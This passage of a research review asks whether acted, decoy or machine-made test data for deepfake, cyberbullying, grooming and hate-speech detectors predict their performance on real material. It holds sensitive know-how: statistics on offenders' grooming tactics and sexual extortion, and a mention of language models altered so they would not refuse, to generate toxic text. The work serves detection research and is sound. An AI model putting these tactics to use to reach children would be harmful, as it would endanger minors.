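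The open detectors improved when the team trained them further on 60% of the collection and tested them on the rest. All three audio detectors reached an AUC of 0.88 or more. The image detectors gained little, but *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung, 2025) showed that poor settings were partly responsible. One of the original three image detectors, a general-purpose vision model with a simple classifier on top, had classified 63% of the images correctly, compared with 61% for always answering "fake". With better settings and a different vision model, the same approach reached 81% and an AUC of 0.89. With only 789 test images, that accuracy is too close to the commercial detector's 82% to tell the two apart.

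These detectors had trained on items from the same collection as the test, so their scores don't show how they would do on deepfakes collected later or in another way. The collection is also harder than ordinary traffic, because users often submitted what they couldn't judge themselves. Testing on it probably understates recall on ordinary deepfakes and almost certainly overstates the false positive rate, since most genuine videos don't make anyone suspicious.

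### Political deepfakes

*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos from the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, most of them from X. *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research* (2024) introduced the database as a resource for studying how political deepfakes spread, mainly in the United States. Ten hired annotators judged every item, and specialists rechecked the disputed ones against fact-checking sites.

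The best of twelve academic detectors had an AUC of 0.75 on images, and the best on videos had 0.74. Commercial tools reached 0.96 on images but only 0.78 on videos. GPT-5, a general-purpose model, beat both groups, with 0.97 on images and 0.85 on videos. Detectors can therefore do well on circulating images, although most academic ones do badly.

The study is less informative about how far the academic detectors fell. Lin and colleagues compare their results with those the developers originally reported on other data. They also count Photoshop edits, memes and cartoons as fake, while the academic detectors were trained on AI-made faces. A detector that passes a cartoon of a politician may be working as intended, so part of the apparent fall comes from different definitions of fake. The published percentages are also possible only if the academic detectors ran on 188 of the images, of which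 15 were genuine. With so few genuine images, an AUC of 0.75 could be off by 0.1 in either direction.

Accuracy is a poor guide here because fakes made up 86% of the images and 82% of the videos. Lin and colleagues compared each tool with a baseline that labels everything fake. Only four of the nine commercial tools beat it on images, and none of the three tested on videos did. Hive Moderation, which had the best AUC on videos, missed 93 of the 141 fakes at its standard threshold. The paper describes this as a tendency to flag real videos, but the percentages fit only if they count missed fakes. The tool ranked fakes above genuine videos fairly well, so a lower threshold would have caught more of them, but an ordinary user can't know where to set it.

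### Voices

Audio researchers have used a collection called In-the-Wild since 2022. It contains 20.8 hours of genuine speech and 17.2 hours of fake speech from 58 public figures, according to *Lightweight Resolution-Aware Audio Deepfake Detection via Cross-Scale Attention and Consistency Learning* (2026). In *Reality Check*, Schäfer and Steinebach (2026) took five detectors trained on the same laboratory recordings and tested them on other laboratory recordings, on In-the-Wild, and on SocialDF, a newer collection taken mainly from Instagram.

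The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes a detector misses equals the share of genuine recordings it wrongly flags. Guessing gives 50%. A detector built on the speech model Wav2Vec2 did best on both sets of circulating material, with an equal error rate of 11% on In-the-Wild and 38% on SocialDF, compared with 7% on the laboratory recordings. Another detector, based on the speech recogniser Whisper, did slightly better on In-the-Wild (23%) than on the laboratory recordings (26%), so circulating material isn't always harder.

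Some of the detectors' errors on SocialDF came from the way the test cut the recordings. The detectors take about four seconds of sound at a time. On the first four seconds of each SocialDF recording, the Wav2Vec2 detector did no better than chance, with an equal error rate of 50%. The rate fell to 38% when Schäfer and Steinebach averaged its scores over the whole recording. They suggest that newer fakes or compression by social networks could explain the remaining error, but their data can't separate the two.

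The equal error rate also makes detectors look better than they would in use, because its threshold is chosen using the correct answers, while in use someone has to set the threshold beforehand. The Wav2Vec2 detector had an F1 score of 91% on In-the-Wild with the ideal threshold, but 65% when a recording was counted as genuine if its estimated probability of being genuine was above 50%.

Averaging AUC over several test sets can hide the same problem. In *When AUC Misleads*, Nguyen, Radoi and colleagues (2026) found this for deepfake detectors on seven benchmarks. For example, a detector might give a genuine item 0.2 and a fake 0.4 on one website, and a genuine item 0.6 and a fake 0.9 on another. Its AUC is 1 on each site. If items from both sites go into one queue, its AUC is 0.75, because the genuine item from the second site scores higher than the fake from the first.

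Older laboratory tests of audio detectors have also become too easy. *DetectZoo* (2026) tested six detectors on a sample from ASVspoof 2019, and all six had an AUC above 0.978. The three audio detectors in Deepfake-Eval-2024 had originally scored 0.99 or more on ASVspoof 2019. Test sets of deepfakes from actual circulation become outdated too. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) notes that neither In-the-Wild nor Deepfake-Eval-2024 contains fakes from the speech generators released in 2024 and 2025, so a good score on either may already overstate how well a detector works on current fakes.

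### The satire result

The largest fall in this field comes from the classifier that Skoularikis and colleagues used to sort AI-generated images by intent. It recognised 95% of the satirical images in a held-out set of the kind it had trained on, but only 14% of the satirical images from Twitter.

The same model recognised 70% of the satire on Reddit. The Twitter figure is based on 436 posts and the Reddit figure on 2,756, and across both sites the model recognised about 62%. Skoularikis and colleagues attribute the low Twitter figure to uneven sampling. Their training data from Twitter contained 3,789 satirical posts and 29,174 pieces of misinformation, which made coming from Twitter a strong clue that a post was misinformation. The satirical tweets in the test were also unusual, since the researchers found them through Community Notes, where someone had thought each one needed an explanation.

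Reliance on the source can't explain everything, though. The model recognised 73% of the art on Twitter, more than on Reddit, even though its training set contained no art from Twitter. Skoularikis and colleagues think the longer text in Twitter posts may have helped. The fall from 95% to 14% mostly reflects a badly balanced training set, so it would be wrong to quote it as the effect of using made-up images in a test.

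### Newer generators, compression and language

Detectors can also fail on laboratory fakes made with new tools. In *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, researchers made more than 500,000 face swaps with two recent tools, and many leading detectors performed poorly on them. *Deepfake Media Generation and Detection in the Generative AI Era* reports significant drops on BioDeepAV, a benchmark made with generators the detectors hadn't been trained on. Unfamiliar generators probably also explain part of the fall on Deepfake-Eval-2024. Two of the video detectors tested on it were on average 21% less accurate on videos that seemed to come from diffusion models, the type of generator behind OpenAI's Sora. The gap shrank to 5% after the detectors were trained on the collection, which includes other such videos.

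However, newer fakes aren't always harder to detect. *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks* (Yermakov, Cech and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 14 benchmarks from 2019 to 2025 and found that difficulty hadn't risen steadily with time. Detectors trained on old but varied data often did well on new benchmarks. Having genuine and fake versions of the same source video in the training data mattered more than the data's age, because a detector then can't succeed by recognising the setting. This suggests that performance depends on whether a detector was trained on similar material, and that the generator's age is only a rough proxy for that. A cleaner test of age would use only circulating deepfakes and vary only their date. *Improving Generalization in Deepfake Detection with Face Foundation Models and Metric Learning* (2025) comes close by using three collections of circulating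 deepfakes from different periods, though the collections also differ in other ways.

The evidence on compression is mixed. In *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, simple changes such as JPEG compression and image enhancement significantly reduced detectors' performance. Lin and colleagues found that further compressing, blurring or rotating the political deepfakes usually changed AUC by less than a tenth, but social networks had already compressed those files, which may already have made them harder to detect. Compression can also make a laboratory test too easy. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that in GenImage, a benchmark of millions of pictures, differences in compression and resolution gave detectors a shortcut. *RADAR Challenge 2026* (2026), a contest for audio detectors, avoids this by applying compression, noise and background music to both genuine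 and fake speech. Comparing a detector's scores on the same files with and without these changes would isolate their effect.

Language seems to explain little of the audio detectors' fall in accuracy. After training on Deepfake-Eval-2024, they were 7% less accurate on other languages than on English, but about four-fifths of the material is in English, so this lowers their overall accuracy by only one or two points. Background music lowered accuracy by 18%. For video, accuracy was 31% lower on clips that mix real and manipulated faces. Laboratory sets rarely contain such clips because their makers usually manipulate a whole clip or leave it alone. Actors could perform in these clips as easily as in any others. These traits overlap, so the percentages can't be added together, and Chandra and colleagues conclude that many of the errors had no cause that a person could identify.

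### How much of the gap comes from the stand-ins?

The Deepfake Detection Challenge comes closest to isolating the effect of staging, because both halves of its hidden set date from about the same time and Facebook chose its main method to match public deepfakes. But the detectors had trained on clips that Facebook made in the same way as the acted half, so they would probably have had an advantage on that half even if the internet videos had also shown paid actors, filmed and edited by somebody else.

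Results from further training suggest that this advantage can be large. After training on part of Deepfake-Eval-2024, the three audio detectors improved from 0.43–0.58 to 0.88–0.92 on that collection. Such a large gain shows that circulating audio can be classified and that the detectors had mostly lacked experience with it, although some of the gain may come from learning features specific to this collection. After further training, the best image detector was still 0.08 below the average on the original test sets, and the best video detector was 0.11 below. Label errors and the selection of suspicious items also contribute to these gaps.

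None of these studies therefore shows how much of the fall is due to staging alone. It could be almost none, with unfamiliar generators, editing and compression causing nearly all of it. To measure the effect of staging, researchers would have to film consenting actors, manipulate the videos with the tools people currently use, post them on the networks where real deepfakes circulate, and download them again. They could then take detectors trained on neither kind of video and compare their scores on the staged videos with their scores on real deepfakes of similar subjects from the same weeks. If the scores still differed, staging would be the most likely cause.

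A test on more stand-ins from the same source will overstate the performance of a detector trained on stand-ins, whether the cause is the acting or the compression, so the distinction makes little practical difference to the tester. The distinction matters more for commercial tools, whose training data outsiders rarely know. Chandra and colleagues and Lin and colleagues tested these tools only on circulating material, so their results don't show how misleading a test with actors would have been. Vendors' own figures don't help much either. Lin and colleagues note that several companies claim more than 98% accuracy, but four of the nine tools they tested on political images were right less than 65% of the time.

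## Do role-played bullying and decoy grooming chats resemble real ones?

In role-played bullying, volunteers write every message. Most grooming detection research uses chats in which a real offender writes to a decoy, an adult posing as a child, so only one side is acted. Researchers have run the same classifiers on acted and real bullying, but for grooming, the comparisons of decoys with real children discussed here cover language rather than classifier scores.

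### Teenagers who play bullies

*Current Limitations in Cyberbullying Detection* (Emmery et al., 2019) describes how AMiCA, a Belgian project on monitoring online risks, collected acted bullying from 200 teenagers aged 14 to 18. The teenagers used a closed social network in groups of six, each with a bully, a victim, two bystanders who helped the bully and two who defended the victim. Each teenager read a description of an invented character, took over that character's account and replied to two invented opening posts, which were mild or severe. This produced 4,889 Dutch messages, 48% of them bullying.

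The experiment began as an anti-bullying exercise to test whether role-playing would make teenagers more willing to defend a victim. It wasn't designed to match the mix of bullying on a real platform, but it does capture how Flemish teenagers write, and it includes bystanders, whom collections of single posts often miss. Van Hee and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic Detection of Cyberbullying in Social Media Text*, labelled the same roles in real posts.

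The role-play lacks a history between the players. Researchers usually define bullying as deliberate harm, repeated over time, against someone with less power. Two opening posts allow little repetition, and the "victim" can log off and doesn't have to face the "bully" at school in that role.

Italian researchers ran a similar exercise on WhatsApp, where most real bullying happens in private chats that outsiders can't scrape. School pupils acted out invented conflicts in group chats, playing the bully, the victim or a supporter of either. In *Cross-Platform Evaluation for Italian Hate Speech Detection*, Corazza, Menini and colleagues (2019) compared classifiers on Italian data from Facebook, Twitter, Instagram and WhatsApp, and described robustness across platforms as an unsolved problem. This comparison can't isolate the effect of acting, because the WhatsApp writers were also younger and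 used a different kind of service.

### Scores on acted, donated and scraped bullying

Emmery and colleagues come closer to isolating it. They used three Dutch collections: 74,383 messages scraped from the question-and-answer site Ask.fm, 363 messages donated by teenagers who had been bullied, and the role-play. The donated messages came from Skype, Facebook and Ask.fm, and included several hate pages about a single person. About 11% of the scraped messages and 42% of the donated ones were bullying.

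Their simple classifier looked only at which words a message contains. They trained it on Ask.fm, on the role-play, or on both, and kept the donated messages for testing. The table gives F1 scores for the bullying class. The last row shows what a program would score if it flagged every message, calculated from the share of bullying in each collection.

| Trained on | Tested on Ask.fm | Tested on role-play | Tested on donated messages |
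|---|---|---|---|
| Ask.fm | 0.598 | 0.516 | 0.495 |
| Role-play | 0.273 | 0.708 | 0.667 |
| Both | 0.608 | 0.681 | 0.516 |
| Nothing (flags everything) | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

Emmery and colleagues conclude that role-play yields plausible bullying and improves classifiers. Their classifier trained on role-play scored 0.273 on Ask.fm. They report it in the text as 0.516, which would be impressive for such a small training set, but in their table 0.516 is the score for training on Ask.fm and testing on role-play.

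Bullying is much rarer on Ask.fm than in the role-play, which by itself lowers F1. A classifier with a recall of 70% and a false positive rate of 25% on both would have an F1 of 0.71 on the role-play and 0.37 on Ask.fm. Prevalence could therefore account for most of the fall from 0.708 to 0.273, so the low score doesn't mean that the role-play taught the classifier nothing useful about Ask.fm. Testers would most like to know how much recall fell, but the paper reports only F1.

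The good result on the donated messages needs the same caution. The classifier trained on role-play beat the one trained on Ask.fm by 0.17 in F1, but flagging every message would also have beaten the Ask.fm classifier. A classifier trained on data that is half bullying will probably flag more messages than one trained on data that is one-ninth bullying, and flagging more tends to raise F1 when 42% of the test messages are bullying. Some of the advantage may come from this rather than from any resemblance between acted and real bullying.

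The role-play was a fairly good substitute for the donated messages as a test set. The three classifiers ranked in the same order on both, and two of them scored within about 0.04 of their scores on the donated messages. The classifier trained on both collections scored 0.165 too high on the role-play. The role-play ranking did not match the ranking on Ask.fm, where the role-play's top classifier came last by a wide margin. The evidence is thin, since it comes from three versions of one simple classifier and 152 donated bullying messages. But the donated messages are the best real material in the study, because the victims themselves picked them out.

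Adding the role-play to the Ask.fm training data raised F1 on single messages by only 0.01 on Ask.fm and 0.02 on the donated messages. The large gain that Emmery and colleagues stress came when they merged all the messages on an Ask.fm profile and tested whether the classifier could tell if any of them was bullying. The classifier trained on both collections scored 0.801 on this task, compared with 0.264 for Ask.fm alone and 0.501 for role-play alone. But the model trained on all the Dutch data scored only 0.379 on the same profiles. Because the score fell when more training data were added, the gain should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

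Real collections can also differ from each other as much as acted and real ones do. In the English half of the study, a classifier trained on Ask.fm scored 0.561 there, 0.444 on Formspring, a similar site, and 0.139 on tweets that other researchers had found by searching for "bully" and "bullying". In many of those tweets, people are talking about bullying rather than bullying someone.

Scraped posts are also a narrow sample of real bullying. Emmery and colleagues trained one classifier on rude comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, where the writers mostly don't know each other. Its score averaged 0.389 on the bullying collections, while the best classifier trained on a single bullying collection averaged 0.351 on the others. The public bullying that researchers can collect apparently consists largely of insults and swearing, which a detector of general rudeness can find. Exclusion,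 gossip and threats that only the victim understands mostly happen in private. Role-play might improve on scraped posts here, because its designers could ask participants to include these kinds of bullying.

### PAN-2012 and Perverted Justice

Grooming research has relied heavily on one collection, from a 2012 contest run by PAN, a series of text analysis competitions. In PAN's *Sexual Predator Identification 2012* (2012), entrants had to find the predators among all the users and the lines that best showed the predators' bad behaviour. Entrants such as Parapar, Losada and Barreiro (2012) argued that people can't keep up with the number of conversations in chat rooms, so platforms need programs that raise alerts.

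The predators' chats came from Perverted Justice, an American group of adult volunteers who posed as minors online. When a man they had talked to was convicted, the group published the transcript. These chats appealed to researchers because a conviction had already established who the offender was, and because anyone could download them, while chats with real children are kept in police files.

According to *Conversation Level Constraints on Pedophile Detection in Chat Rooms*, a paper by one of the teams, the training set had 66,914 conversations among 97,671 users, of whom 142 (0.15%) were predators. Grooming was therefore rare in the contest data, as it is in life. The predators took part in 2,015 conversations, about 14 each. If those conversations were independent, a measured recall of 80% would have a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. But conversations by the same predator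 resemble each other, and with 142 predators the margin is closer to 7 points.

The organisers took many of the harmless conversations from public logs of internet discussion channels, often about technical subjects, and others from Omegle, a site that paired strangers for anonymous chats. A classifier can separate a discussion of web standards from a grooming chat by topic alone. The Omegle chats are harder to separate because some are sexual conversations between adults, but they too differ from the predators' chats in source and format.

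PAN-2012's harmless chats don't include the kinds that would most confuse a classifier in a service for children, such as a coach arranging a lift with a player, an older cousin asking about school, or two 15-year-olds flirting. The false positive rate on PAN-2012 is therefore a poor estimate of the rate on such a service. Also, if the harmless chats are easy to separate from grooming, a tester can set a low threshold without causing many false alarms, and recall at that threshold looks high. With more confusing harmless chats, the tester would need a higher threshold, which would lower recall.

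The labels for the second task were also rough. PAN gave no guidelines on which lines counted as grooming, so *Conversation Level Constraints* built a dictionary around the stages in an existing account of the crime, from gathering information about the child and isolating them from adults to arranging a meeting.

PAN-2012 has another weakness as a test for language models. Its transcripts have been on the web for years, so a model may have been trained on them and on the outcome of each case. PAN faced an early version of this problem and asked entrants not to use outside material, because the data were public. A developer can't easily enforce that rule on a model already trained on much of the web.

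### Decoys, police officers and real children

*Implications of Using Internet Sting Corpora to Approximate Underage Victims* (Ringenberg, Seigfried-Spellar and Rayz, 2021) compares 60 American chats involving convicted offenders. In 20 the offender was talking to a Perverted Justice volunteer, in 20 to a police officer posing as a child, and in 20 to a real child. Local, state and federal agencies supplied the last two groups. The researchers marked where each of 14 tactics occurred.

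The volunteer decoys' chats were the longest, averaging 1,425 lines, compared with 523 for real children and 257 for police officers. Earlier psychological work had predicted that stings would be short, because the decoy wants evidence quickly. Some of the difference is an artefact of the police transcripts, which were rarely complete. Some stopped when the officer had enough evidence or moved to another app.

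A classifier is more likely to catch a longer chat because it has more chances to flag it. If a classifier read a grooming chat in blocks of 100 lines and had an independent 20% chance of flagging each block, it would catch 96% of chats with 14 blocks but only 67% of those with five.

Six of the 14 tactics differed significantly between the groups. The table shows the share of chats in which each occurred.

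| Tactic | Volunteer decoys | Police officers | Real children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioning the age difference | 95% | 90% | 35% |
| Asking about sexual history | 95% | 75% | 50% |
| Asking what the child would be willing to do | 85% | 25% | 55% |
| Discussing phone calls | 75% | 25% | 55% |
| Compliments | 100% | 83% | 65% |
| Handing control of the conversation to the other person | 100% | 70% | 75% |

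Every tactic was most common with the volunteers, but a long chat is more likely to contain any given tactic at least once. Length can't explain why sexual history, compliments and the age difference all came up more often in the police chats, which were the shortest, than in the chats with real children. The age difference shows by far the largest gap, 90% against 35%, and has one of the two smallest p-values of the 14 comparisons. Some of the weaker results, such as the one for handing over control (p = 0.03), could easily be due to chance because the researchers tested so many tactics.

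Age came up less in the real chats because the children often already knew the offender, so both knew about the age difference and had no need to discuss it. A decoy is a stranger who typically gives an age, sex and location early on, and the prosecution needs the man to acknowledge that he is talking to a minor. When real children did mention their age, they sometimes treated it as a personal fault.

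The supposed child also behaved differently in ways that Ringenberg and colleagues describe but didn't count:

- Decoys and officers pretended not to understand euphemisms, and repeatedly asked the man what he meant or what the two would do when they met. The researchers saw no such feigned ignorance in the children's chats, where the offender did most of the prompting.
- Asked for a picture, decoys tended to ask what kind, and sometimes mentioned that they were in pyjamas. Real children were more likely to send one.
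- To avoid a meeting or a webcam, decoys invented angry parents, homework and broken cameras. Real children rarely made such excuses, and ended uncomfortable conversations faster and more firmly.
- Some decoys announced that they were younger than their profile said. No real child did this, and it seemed to make offenders suspicious.

One annotator marked 51 of the 60 chats, so these observations rest mainly on one person's reading. The study also provides little evidence about the stages of grooming, such as forming a friendship, assessing the risk of discovery and introducing sex. Most chats in all three groups contained every stage, and the researchers didn't compare the order or pace of the stages.

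### Threats and blackmail

If decoy chats contain no threats, a test on them can't show whether a classifier recognises threats. Chiang and Grant studied one offender's chats with real children and found open pressure and sexual extortion, in which he threatened to spread a child's pictures. When some children resisted, he coerced them further, and some bargained or begged. Published decoy data seemed to contain neither open pressure nor extortion. Schneevogt, Chiang and Grant (2018) set out to check this in the Perverted Justice transcripts in *Do Perverted Justice chat logs contain examples of Overt Persuasion*. Ringenberg and colleagues cite the study among those that link coercion to a difference between decoys and real victims.

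The study's own 60 chats showed no significant difference in coercion or sexual violence, but this is weak evidence against a difference. With two groups of 20, a tactic could occur in four of the children's chats and none of the decoys' without the result being significant. The evidence for a difference comes from an even smaller sample, a single offender. But there is also a practical reason to expect little sexual blackmail of decoys. Blackmail of this kind normally requires a picture that the victim is afraid will be shared, and a decoy who keeps claiming to have a broken camera doesn't supply one.

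### The offender's half

Decoy chats contain a real offender's words, which role-play cannot offer, but the decoy influences what he writes. If the decoy asks what he means, he spells it out, so his messages may be more explicit even when a classifier is tested on them alone. In *The DVL in the Details*, her dissertation on the same three kinds of chat, Ringenberg notes that decoys and police are not allowed to initiate contact, which gives them a reason to draw the offender out instead.

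Ringenberg and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that men caught in stings differ from those who abuse real children and may be less skilled at grooming. The published transcripts also include only men who failed to notice the decoy and were convicted. These transcripts are unlikely to include an offender who spends months building a friendship or who already knows the child from a sports club.

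This evidence suggests that recall will be lower on chats with real children, but Ringenberg and colleagues didn't run a classifier on their 60 chats, so they show a difference in language, not a fall in recall. The size of any fall would depend on which features the classifier uses. If a classifier caught 95% of chats that mention the age difference and 60% of those that don't, the shares in the table would give it a recall of 93% on the volunteers' chats and 72% on the children's. This difference wouldn't affect a classifier that ignored age. Recall could rise for a classifier that relies on requests for pictures, if real offenders make them more often because children comply.

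Reweighting the decoy chats wouldn't help much. Only about 5% of them don't mention the age difference, compared with 65% of the children's chats, so each of those decoy chats would need a weight of 13. For PAN's 142 predators, the estimate would then depend mostly on about seven men. Reweighting also couldn't add behavior that is missing from the decoy chats, such as a child sending a picture and then pleading with the man not to share it.

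The bias can also enter before the test. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Online child sexual offenders' language use in real-time chats* (2021) recommends research on offenders' tactics to help decide which words and phrases software should scan for. If developers draw that list from stings, it will favour the explicit talk that decoys elicit, and it will then do well when tested on other stings. The institute expects the same research to help undercover officers plan their replies. Officers who learned from chats with real children might become more realistic decoys, though they still couldn't send pictures or agree to everything a frightened child might.

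A direct test would run one classifier, at one threshold, on decoy chats and on chats with real children, and report recall on each. Sixty chats would be enough to reveal a large drop in recall, but access to the children's chats usually depends on the police. Tudini, Ey and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting children online*, an Australian study of how grooming chats open, thank a federal police detective for advice on whom to approach for data. Platforms would most like to detect grooming in the opening messages, before any abuse takes place, but this is probably where decoy chats are least realistic. A decoy's first messages tell a stranger that he is talking to a child, whereas a real victim may have known the man for years before the first message.

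## Can written-to-order or machine-made hateful posts replace real ones?

Possessing hate speech is mostly legal, and much of it is public, so researchers can compare stand-ins with real posts without going through the police. They still have reasons to use stand-ins. Hateful posts are rare in ordinary traffic and take a lot of reading to find, and a meme may contain a picture that somebody else owns.

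### Memes rebuilt from licensed pictures

A meme can be hateful even if its picture and its text would each be harmless alone. In 2020 Facebook published Hateful Memes, a set of 10,000 memes for testing whether detectors can combine the two. According to *MARMOT* (2021), Facebook found most of the memes on its own site. The published versions use pictures from the photo agency Getty (*HateProof*, 2023). Facebook also made harmless near-copies of hateful memes by changing only the picture or only the text. By the breakdown in *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (2020), four-fifths of the harmless memes are near-copies.

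The near-copies stop a detector from succeeding on the text or the picture alone, but building them introduced a new shortcut. Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021) note in *Memes in the Wild* that the winner of Facebook's contest exploited a statistical pattern created by how the dataset was built. Memes on a real social network wouldn't have that pattern.

Kirk and colleagues collected 2,840 memes from Pinterest and compared models on samples of Facebook and Pinterest memes. In each sample, 37% of the memes were hateful. Facebook supplies the text of each meme in a file, but the text of Pinterest memes has to be extracted from the image. The researchers therefore tested the models on the Facebook memes twice, once with the supplied text and once with text extracted by a program called Tesseract. The table gives F1 scores, and its last row shows what a program would score if it flagged every meme,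 calculated from the share of hateful memes.

| Model | Facebook, supplied text | Facebook, text read by program | Pinterest, text read by program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late Fusion (text and picture) | 0.499 | 0.471 | 0.377 |
| MMBT-Grid (text and picture) | 0.396 | 0.328 | 0.351 |
| Concat BERT (text and picture) | 0.321 | 0.278 | 0.184 |
| Text BERT (text only) | 0.408 | 0.320 | 0.327 |
| Image-Grid (picture only) | 0.226 | 0.226 | 0.351 |
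| CLIP, no training on Facebook's memes | 0.509 | 0.509 | 0.543 |
| CLIP, with such training | 0.556 | 0.556 | 0.569 |
| Nothing (flags everything) | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

Using Tesseract to read the memes' text explains the text-only model's entire drop in performance, since the model did no worse on Pinterest memes than on Facebook memes read the same way. It explains only 0.03 of Late Fusion's 0.12 drop. Differences in format may explain some of the rest, since about 23% of the Pinterest memes were plain text or screenshots of conversations, while Facebook's set consists of traditional captioned pictures. Another text-recognition program, EasyOCR, might also have helped because it had read the Pinterest memes more accurately than Tesseract.

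The two CLIP models' performance didn't fall. CLIP's developers had trained it on about 400 million captioned images from the internet, which were far more varied than the images in Facebook's set.

These results are weak evidence about how well any detector would work on real memes. Flagging everything would have beaten all five of the other models on every sample. The Pinterest labels come from search terms, so a meme counted as hateful if it turned up in a search for "sexist memes" and as harmless if it turned up under "wholesome". A low score may therefore partly reflect Pinterest's search engine. The effect of the supplied text is much better established, because it appears on the same Facebook memes with the same labels. It is also easy to remove by making every detector extract the text from the picture.

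### Machine-made bullying

In *Synthetic vs. Gold*, Kazemi, Kalaivendan and colleagues (2025) compared machine-made bullying chats with human-written ones as training data. They call the human-written chats authentic, but these are the English version of the WhatsApp role-play by school pupils, so both sets are stand-ins for real bullying.

The researchers gave three language models the same invented conflicts that the pupils had acted out. They trained a small classifier on the resulting messages and tested it on 439 messages written by pupils, of which 30.3% were harmful. They repeated each experiment at least 45 times and averaged the results.

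| Training messages written by | Labelled by | Accuracy on pupils' messages |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils | Experts | 81.5% |
| Pupils | Llama | 79.1% |
| Pupils | GPT-4o | 77.9% |
| Pupils | Grok-2 | 75.2% |
| Llama, same amount | Machine | 73.4% |
| Llama, twice the amount | Machine | 75.8% |
| GPT-4o, twice the amount | Machine | 70.4% |
| Grok-2, twice the amount | Machine | 54.2% |
| Nobody (calls everything harmless) | | 69.7% |

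Machine-made labels lowered the classifier's score much less than machine-made messages did. The best machine labels lowered it by 2.4 percentage points, while the best machine-made messages lowered it by 5.7, even with twice as many of them. The classifier reached 73.7% with only a fifth of the pupils' messages, so about 350 messages by pupils were as useful as 1,753 by Llama.

The classifier trained on GPT-4o's chats learned almost nothing from them, as it was about as accurate as calling every message harmless, which would have been right 69.7% of the time. The classifier trained on Grok's chats did far worse. Its error rate means that it wrongly flagged at least 22% of the harmless messages, even if it missed every harmful one. These results fit the later comparison by Kazemi and colleagues, which found that GPT-4o toned bullying down and Grok exaggerated it. Llama's chats were the closest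 to the pupils' in that study too.

*Synthetic vs. Gold* has no final test on machine-made messages, but a footnote reports how accurate each classifier was during training on held-back messages from the same source as its training data. Accuracy often exceeded 90% on machine-made messages but usually stayed below 83% on the pupils' messages. A developer with only machine-made chats might therefore have expected 90% and got between 54% and 76%. The exact gap is uncertain because accuracy also depends on the share of harmful messages, which may have differed between the sources.

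Machine-made text can work better as training data than it did here. *PersonaHate* trained a classifier of similar size on 67,000 generated texts about 34 groups, and it averaged an F1 of nearly 78% on four benchmarks, three of them written by people. *ToxiGAN* (2026) found that when labelled data were scarce, adding generated toxic text could help as much as adding real labelled examples. Text that is good for training can still be bad for testing. Extra examples of a rare kind of abuse may help a classifier learn the right distinctions, but a test set meant to estimate recall also needs to contain each kind of abuse in the right proportion.

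*PersonaHate* also reports that the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 85.3% on the machine-made HateBench and 55.5% on a collection of posts from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. It ranked first of four detectors on HateBench and last on the collected posts. But it also ranked first on another human-written set, so the difference between machine-made and human-written posts doesn't fully explain the reversal.

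### Fewer insults, used more often

Kazemi and colleagues suspected that machine-made messages were easy to classify because they were too alike. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) found this sameness in machine-written text in general, whose vocabulary grew much more slowly than that of human text as the amount of text increased.

For toxic text, the most direct evidence comes from Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*. They altered language models so that they wouldn't refuse, then asked them to rewrite harmless sentences as toxic ones. The human-written collection contained 390 distinct insults, and the ten machine-made collections contained between 293 and 386. The repetition was more striking than the missing words, with a single swear word making up 56% of all uses of the five most common insults in one model's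 output, compared with 42% for the most common one in the human-written text.

Pletenev and colleagues then used each collection to train a program that removes insults. The program trained on human-written text left 34 distinct insults in its output, and those trained on machine-made text left between 36 and 49. They attribute the difference to the machine-made text's smaller vocabulary, but their figures support this only weakly. Among the ten machine-made collections, the one with the fewest distinct insults produced one of the better programs, which left 37, and one with 363 insults produced the worst. Repetition or some other difference may matter more than vocabulary size.

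Repetition makes a test set effectively smaller than it looks. If half of 1,000 generated posts rely on the same swear word, a detector that flags that word gets those 500 right, and testers learn little about how it handles the other words people use.

### One day on Twitter

Real posts can mislead as badly as invented ones if they are a poor sample. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sampled from nearly all the tweets posted on 21 September 2022, taking 20,000 at random in each of eight languages and another 20,000 from each of four countries where Twitter users mostly write in English. Three people labelled each tweet. On average, 0.7% were hateful.

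For comparison, the researchers combined existing academic collections, which consist mostly of real posts found by searching for particular words or topics. They also used *HateCheck*, the set of handmade test sentences.

The measure was average precision, which averages a detector's precision over all levels of recall. A perfect detector scores 100%, and one that guesses scores about the same as the share of posts that are hateful. Across all detectors, languages and countries, the average score was 87.2% on *HateCheck*, 40% on the academic collections and 9.4% on the random tweets. The table gives the scores of Google's Perspective, which was the best detector on the random tweets in every language but German.

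| Language | Academic collections | *HateCheck* | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 18.7% | 89.6% | 10.2% |
| English | 58.9% | 95.1% | 10.1% |
| French | 40.1% | 96.9% | 37.7% |
| German | 53.6% | 96.0% | 18.8% |
| Indonesian | 65.5% | – | 11.1% |
| Portuguese | 30.9% | 94.6% | 14.5% |
| Spanish | 50.9% | 96.0% | 34.1% |
| Turkish (not officially supported) | 31.4% | – | 6.5% |

Part of this fall would occur even if hate were equally easy to recognise in all three places, because precision falls with prevalence. The low scores on the random tweets are still realistic, since hate is that rare in practice, but they don't show that recall fell.

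Other results in *HateDay* depend less on prevalence. If moderators read the highest-scoring 1% of tweets, they would find only 20% to 40% of the hateful ones in most of the languages and countries. At the average prevalence of 0.7%, between 14% and 28% of the tweets they read would be hateful, which means a recall of 20% to 40% at a false positive rate of roughly 0.7% to 0.9%. To find more than 80% of hateful tweets, they would have to read at least a tenth of all tweets, or 5.1 million a day in English alone.

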